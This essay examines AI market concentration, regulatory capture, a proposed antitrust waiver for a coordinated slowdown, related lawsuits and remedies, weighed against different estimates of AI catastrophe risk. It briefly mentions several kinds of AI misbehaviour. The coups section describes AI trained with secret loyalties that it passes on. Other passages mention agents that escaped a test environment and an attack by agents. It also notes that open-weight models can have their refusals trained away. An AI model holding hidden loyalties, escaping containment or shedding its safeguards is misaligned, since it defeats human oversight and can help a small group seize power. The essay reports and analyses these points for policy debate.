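Nvidia has long dominated sales of AI chips, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced ones. The data centres that house those chips also have few owners. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, said in December 2025 that three companies controlled two-thirds of the country's cloud computing capacity, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Brookings Panelists* (2025). His figure is a year old and covers all cloud computing, so it is only a rough guide to AI.

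A handful of companies control frontier models too, and Brookings notes that they depend on chip and cloud markets that were already concentrated. But the leaders' position in models looks less secure. David Bellamy works at the Institute of Foundation Models, which develops open-source AI tools with backing from the United Arab Emirates. He estimates that the institute's model is about six months behind the best from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to NPR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*.

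According to Just Security, Chris Meserole, who runs the industry body Frontier Model Forum, testified that American models once led foreign ones by 12 to 18 months and now lead by four to six. He attributed this partly to distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a rival's model. The Forum's members have an interest in complaining about copying, but both estimates suggest that a competitor can catch up on models within months, faster than anyone could build a rival to the chipmaker TSMC.

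Market concentration is a different problem from power concentration, in which a few people or one state gain lasting political control through AI. A company that sold 80% of the world's AI services could overcharge its customers and still be unable to overthrow a government. A president might use AI to seize power even in a country with ten competing AI companies, if the security forces used systems that obeyed only the president.

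### If extinction is very unlikely

A person who puts the risk near zero sees little safety to gain from a slowdown, so even modest damage to competition can outweigh that gain. LeCun made this argument on X in October 2023. He accused Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind of attempting regulatory capture, in which a regulator ends up serving the companies it is supposed to control. He wrote that if campaigns about extinction succeeded, the result would be a real catastrophe in which "a small number of companies will control AI". He feared those companies would then control most of the information people see, harming democracy and cultural diversity.

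LeCun worked for Meta at the time. Meta published open-weight models, which anyone can run or modify, so it stood to lose from restrictions on them. His argument still follows from his estimate of the risk.

David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, has made the same charge more bluntly. In October 2025 he accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". In August 2026 he attacked a proposed body to test models before release, calling it a "DMV for AI" after the American vehicle-licensing offices known for their queues. He predicted that China would win while American models waited for approval. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), a partisan article supporting him, collects these remarks.

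Sacks only partly fits this pattern. In 2025 he called AI growing beyond human control a legitimate concern, but complained that Anthropic was exaggerating it. He has also said his biggest worry is a company training a superintelligence to see itself as a being with moral status, free to reject human instructions. That is a fear about loss of control, even if he wants very different policies from most people who share it.

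Amodei replies that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage. He pointed out that several regulations it supported exempted companies below a revenue threshold (Fortune, 2026). These exemptions answer the simplest form of the charge well, since a rule can't bankrupt exempt companies. They are less reassuring for a company that has just grown past the threshold and must follow the rules while competing with firms hundreds of times its size.

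AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage* finds a subtler kind of capture in the White House accord that six companies signed in September. The accord asks for controls that the signatories largely have already, and it says these "may make sense to codify into laws". So far this capture is only a prediction. If Congress did codify the controls, the leading companies would have written the rules and complied in advance, while mid-sized and open-weight developers would have to build the same controls from scratch.

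The regulatory capture argument is about who gains from a rule, so it isn't evidence that the danger is small. Companies that sell fire doors profit from fire regulations, but fire is still dangerous. The argument is a good reason to oppose a slowdown for people who already think extinction is very unlikely, but for everyone else it is mainly a reason to choose rules that the leading companies did not write.

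### If catastrophe is nearly certain

Yudkowsky and Soares expect superintelligence built with current techniques to kill everyone, whoever builds it. If nobody can control such a system, owning it brings no lasting advantage, and it matters little whether a monopolist or one of 20 competitors owns it. A more competitive market would still benefit people in the years before a catastrophe, but most of its long-term value would depend on people surviving.

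Concentration might even be useful on this view, because a government can stop three companies more easily than 300. The off switch that Barnett and Scher want also depends on tracking advanced chips, which would be far harder if dozens of countries could manufacture them. An antitrust policy that spread chip-making around the world would help buyers but make a halt harder to enforce.

People who expect catastrophe can still worry about political power. A worldwide off switch would give great authority to whoever operated it. Barnett and Scher saw some danger of harmful lock-in, such as a permanent dictatorship, even under the halt they favour.

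The AI Futures Project is a clearer exception to the pattern. According to Buteau's summary, *AI 2040* treats it as unacceptable for the race to end either with people losing control of AI or with a handful of company leaders, officials or countries having superintelligence to themselves for a time. Its slowdown would make AI research public so that many companies and countries could catch up with the leaders. Although Kokotajlo thinks AI would probably turn on its owners, the plan is supposed to leave people in control, so it matters very much who those people are.

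### Between the extremes

Someone who puts the risk at 25% has reasons both to favour and to oppose market concentration. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, warns that commercial pressure could push companies to cut corners on safety. With fewer companies competing, each might have more time to be careful. But this person also sees a 75% chance that people keep control of AI, in which case a dominant company or government could abuse it.

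An invented example shows how this affects the ranking. Suppose that, if AI does not take over first, the chance that a small group of people uses it to seize lasting power is 2% when several developers compete and 10% when one is far ahead. The leading developer, however, has time for the safety work described earlier, and three people value that work differently. In the table, "either disaster" means an AI takeover or a seizure of power by people.

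| View of the risk | AI takeover, several rivals | AI takeover, one leader | Either disaster, several rivals | Either disaster, one leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near certain | 95% | 94% | 95.1% | 94.6% |
| In between | 25% | 20% | 26.5% | 28.0% |
| Near zero | 0.01% | 0.008% | 2.0% | 10.0% |

The pessimist hardly cares whether one developer leads or several compete, while the sceptic has a strong reason to prevent a monopoly. Someone between these positions would consider a single leader slightly worse. They would prefer a single leader if the chance of a human seizing power under that arrangement were below about 8%, but nobody can estimate the chance that precisely. People with the same p(doom) can therefore disagree about whether a single cautious leader would be safer.

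Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) explain in *AI-Enabled Coups* why the chance of a seizure of power might not be small. People trying to take over a country have always needed soldiers and officials, who can refuse to help. AI that did their work could remove that check. They describe three main dangers. Leaders could replace staff with AI that is openly loyal to them. Someone could train AI to have secret loyalties, which it might pass on to the systems it helps build. A small group could also have exclusive access to AI that is extremely good at strategy, hacking or weapons design. A single project with a long lead makes all three easier.

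Progress on alignment does not remove these dangers. An AI that reliably does what its developers want is also more useful to developers who want to seize power. Someone whose p(doom) falls because alignment seems to be going well should therefore rank power concentration higher among their worries. This may partly explain why the leaders surveyed at the Summit on Existential Security most wanted more resources for preventing AI-enabled human takeover.

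Amodei expresses a similar fear about governments. When CBS asked whether he would hand over his technology to the government, he said a single government could abuse it "just as easily as a single company could". He would prefer some kind of joint oversight by elected governments. Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* objects that nobody voted for companies to build such AI. A private company currently writes Claude's constitution, the document that sets out how Claude should behave, and the article quotes Amodei saying that he would not yet give legislatures a role in writing it because they are too slow.

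### The request for an antitrust waiver

US law lets any company delay its own models, but agreeing with competitors to do so is legally much riskier, because the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements, such as price-fixing, almost automatically. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits.

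According to Legal 500's *Demandados por querer ir más despacio (Video)* (2026), the law firm Vinson & Elkins thinks joint safety tests and sharing threat information are lawful under this rule. The firm considers the rule a fragile defence for a pact to slow innovation, because an agreement between rivals to produce less is close to the core of what antitrust law prohibits. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* adds that existing safe harbours, such as the one for joint research ventures, would only partly protect such a pact.

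That is the background to Amodei's request in September that the government mediate talks between AI companies "or at least enable" them by issuing a narrow waiver for certain conversations about safety. By early October the requests had become much broader. Koenig (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for an exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. The difference matters because companies that only talk about safety can still compete as hard as before.

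Altman did not think companies had to wait for an exemption before starting, and antitrust officials from both parties were sceptical of granting one. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said, "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging". Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes both Ferguson and Jonathan Kanter, who led the Justice Department's antitrust division under President Biden. Kanter said that genuine collaboration on safety needs no exemption because the law does not prohibit it. The division's current head, Stanley Woodward, promised a meeting to anyone at a frontier company with a specific concern.

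Woodward also alluded to a 2014 policy statement that reassured companies about sharing cybersecurity information. The statement is a good model for reporting dangerous flaws in AI systems, but Mondaq notes that it covers technical details of threats and defences, and does not necessarily settle whether competitors may coordinate release dates or the pace of development. Officials have therefore reassured companies most about the activities that were already least risky.

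Legal uncertainty could still do harm, because, as Lawfare argues, even the possibility of an antitrust case can deter cautious companies from useful cooperation. The Biden administration withdrew the official 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors at the end of its term. ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026) notes that the two antitrust agencies opened an inquiry into possible new guidance in February 2026.

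The replies to that inquiry don't divide neatly between supporters and opponents of regulation. CEI, a free-market group, asked for guidance that would help companies collaborate on AI safety and security. The investment firm a16z (2026) wanted the agencies to stay highly suspicious of competitors that share plans for future innovation. Companies would need to exchange that sort of information to slow down together.

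In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked antitrust experts whether agreements to slow AI for safety need special protection. Most opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance would be useful, according to the Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Several suggested business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells a company whether it expects to challenge a particular plan. One expert said that industries have often used safety as cover for anticompetitive standards.

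Another respondent raised a more basic difficulty, citing a 1978 Supreme Court case. The National Society of Professional Engineers had banned competitive bidding and argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings, but the court rejected that defence. If the precedent applies to AI, judges may not be able to count a lower risk of extinction as a benefit that outweighs a loss of competition. The Chamber published the answers without names or a count, so they show how some experts reason but not how many hold each view.

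Hanley and Rao (2026) take a harder line in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, a Washington Monthly proposal that calls the request for an exemption "a ruse" and sets out how to structure safety talks until Washington provides real leadership. In Mondaq's view, companies should define any collaboration narrowly, limit exchanges of commercially sensitive information, keep making their own decisions and check that the arrangement doesn't shut out competitors. Under those conditions, two companies could compare how their agents escaped from a test environment but could not agree to postpone their next models.

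The waiver therefore seems unnecessary for most safety work and too weak to produce a real slowdown. People who think shared testing would remove most of the danger have little reason to support the waiver. Those who think all the leading developers must slow down together need a law or a government order, because talks alone would not make any developer slow down.

### The lawsuits

On 18 September, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. They argue that the companies illegally agreed to slow down, which would make subscriptions worth less (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They say Amodei made the offer in his essay of 12 September, and Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk accepted it in approving posts they published the same day. They also claim that competitors may not "decide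 among themselves that competition is too dangerous", according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*.

The plaintiffs' lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, says AI could kill everyone if private agreements between profit-seeking companies control its safety. The plaintiffs accept that AI development needs to slow down, but call Amodei's plan a "shortcut" that "substitutes collective restraint for individual accountability", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. They fear both extinction and a cartel, which is another combination of views that you couldn't predict from p(doom) alone.

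The case is still at an early stage. SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the other defendants and invoke arbitration, which the plaintiffs opposed in late October (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reported on 16 November that the judge had refused to separate SpaceXAI. The decision was procedural, and the case was still pending on 19 November.

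The plaintiffs may struggle to prove an agreement, since praising a rival's essay in public is different from promising to hold back a product. But even a weak case can discourage companies from cooperating, because agency guidance would not stop private plaintiffs from suing.

The leading companies face one suit for allegedly agreeing to slow down. In another, filed on 12 November, four non-profit organisations asked a California court to stop OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI from developing or releasing new models, according to Tom's Guide's *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building*. If the non-profits won, the order would bind only those five companies, so smaller developers could use the time to catch up.

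### Whether a slowdown would lock in the leaders

Smaller companies mostly fear the reverse. Bellamy told NPR that in an industry-wide freeze, "whoever has the strongest model today is going to dominate the market share". Nick Frosst, a co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, said that a blanket slowdown arranged in private would lock in the advantage of the few companies with the most computing power, capital and customers. Alvaro Bedoya, a former FTC commissioner, warned that companies locked out of a market end up selling themselves to the leader or closing.

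The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* adds a financial motive for a joint slowdown. Frontier companies spend enormous sums on training because they fear falling behind, and slowing down together would let them spend less without that fear. The essay compares the idea to cartels that the US government encouraged during the Great Depression. The incentive is plausible, but a company could have it and still be right about the danger. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, takes roughly that position. He agrees with Amodei that commercial racing leads to terrible outcomes, and concludes that the industry should not be trusted to police itself.

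The strength of the objection depends on which companies have to slow down. A freeze on everyone would preserve Bellamy's six-month gap, but Amodei's proposed law would impose a wait of 60 to 90 days only on developers with much stronger new models. If only the leader had to wait, two such delays would add up to four to six months, so in principle a follower could nearly catch up after two generations of models.

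The leaders would keep some advantages, because they could use the slowdown to sign up customers, buy chips and improve products based on their existing models. A follower that caught up would then face the same restrictions with less money. But a slowdown that applies only at the frontier should narrow the gap between models, so slowdowns do not necessarily protect the leaders.

### Remedies compared

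The main remedies affect the risk of catastrophe and market concentration differently. The judgements in this table assume that governments and companies carry out each remedy reasonably well.

| Remedy | Risk of catastrophe | Market concentration | Power concentration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antitrust exemption for a private slowdown | lower if the companies keep their word | probably higher | a few executives decide the pace |
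| Licensing before release | lower if the tests find real dangers | probably higher | officials decide who may release AI |
| Open-weight models | probably higher as abilities grow | lower for models, little change for chips | harder for one group to have exclusive access |
| Antitrust guidance | slightly lower | little change | little change |
| Public rules for all frontier firms | lower if governments enforce them | depends on cost and thresholds | depends on who oversees the regulator |

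Open-weight models create the sharpest conflict between the aims. They give customers an alternative to a few sellers, and can help defenders as well as competitors. According to The American Conservative, Hugging Face used GLM, an open-weight model, to analyse the attack by OpenAI's agents after safeguards prevented Claude from helping. But a closed model's owner can monitor users and block dangerous requests. Just Security notes that users of an open-weight model can cheaply train away its refusals. The developer also can't recall copies that people have downloaded.

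LeCun would accept those drawbacks because he thinks the worst outcomes are very unlikely. MIRI would not, because every published model gives more groups a starting point. People with views between these two might reasonably favour publishing models until tests show that they could help someone cause a catastrophe, and restricting them after that. Open weights would still do little to reduce the market power of Nvidia, TSMC or the cloud companies, because people need computing power to run the models.

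Licensing works against concentration only if approval is quick and cheap. Suppose complying with a licence costs $20 million a year. That is 0.1% of revenue for a company earning $20 billion and 20% for one earning $100 million. Exempting small companies would remove this burden, but a small company with an efficient training method, or a stolen model, might build something very dangerous. A government could base the threshold on what a model can do and pay for small developers' tests. This would protect competition better than a licence fee and would be safer than an exemption based on revenue.

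Public rules have the broadest appeal, although their supporters give different reasons. One of the Chamber's experts preferred advance regulation to any antitrust exemption, because the major developers had shown that their own incentives don't keep AI safe. Amodei also wrote in his November essay that nobody should trust self-regulation as a complete solution. He wants a federal law to set minimum standards that states may exceed, and says complying with it should not protect a company from lawsuits over harm it causes. thezvi strongly agrees on both points. A company that only wanted to keep out competitors would have little reason to ask for either.

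Enforcement may be harder than writing the rules. thezvi warns that companies could game the required risk assessments, and reports that evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI haven't received the full employee-like access they were promised, because the companies are protecting trade secrets. Competition is one reason for that secrecy. Publishing more research, as in *AI 2040*, would give companies less to hide and help those that are behind catch up, but it would also spread methods that people might misuse.

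If American law slowed only American companies, some customers might switch to Chinese open-weight models such as Kimi or DeepSeek, which would reduce the leaders' market share without making the world much safer. An international agreement could bind companies in other countries too, but those countries may suspect that the current leaders designed it for their own benefit. China Daily, a state newspaper, has described Amodei's plan as a club that drafted its membership rules before announcing the guest list.
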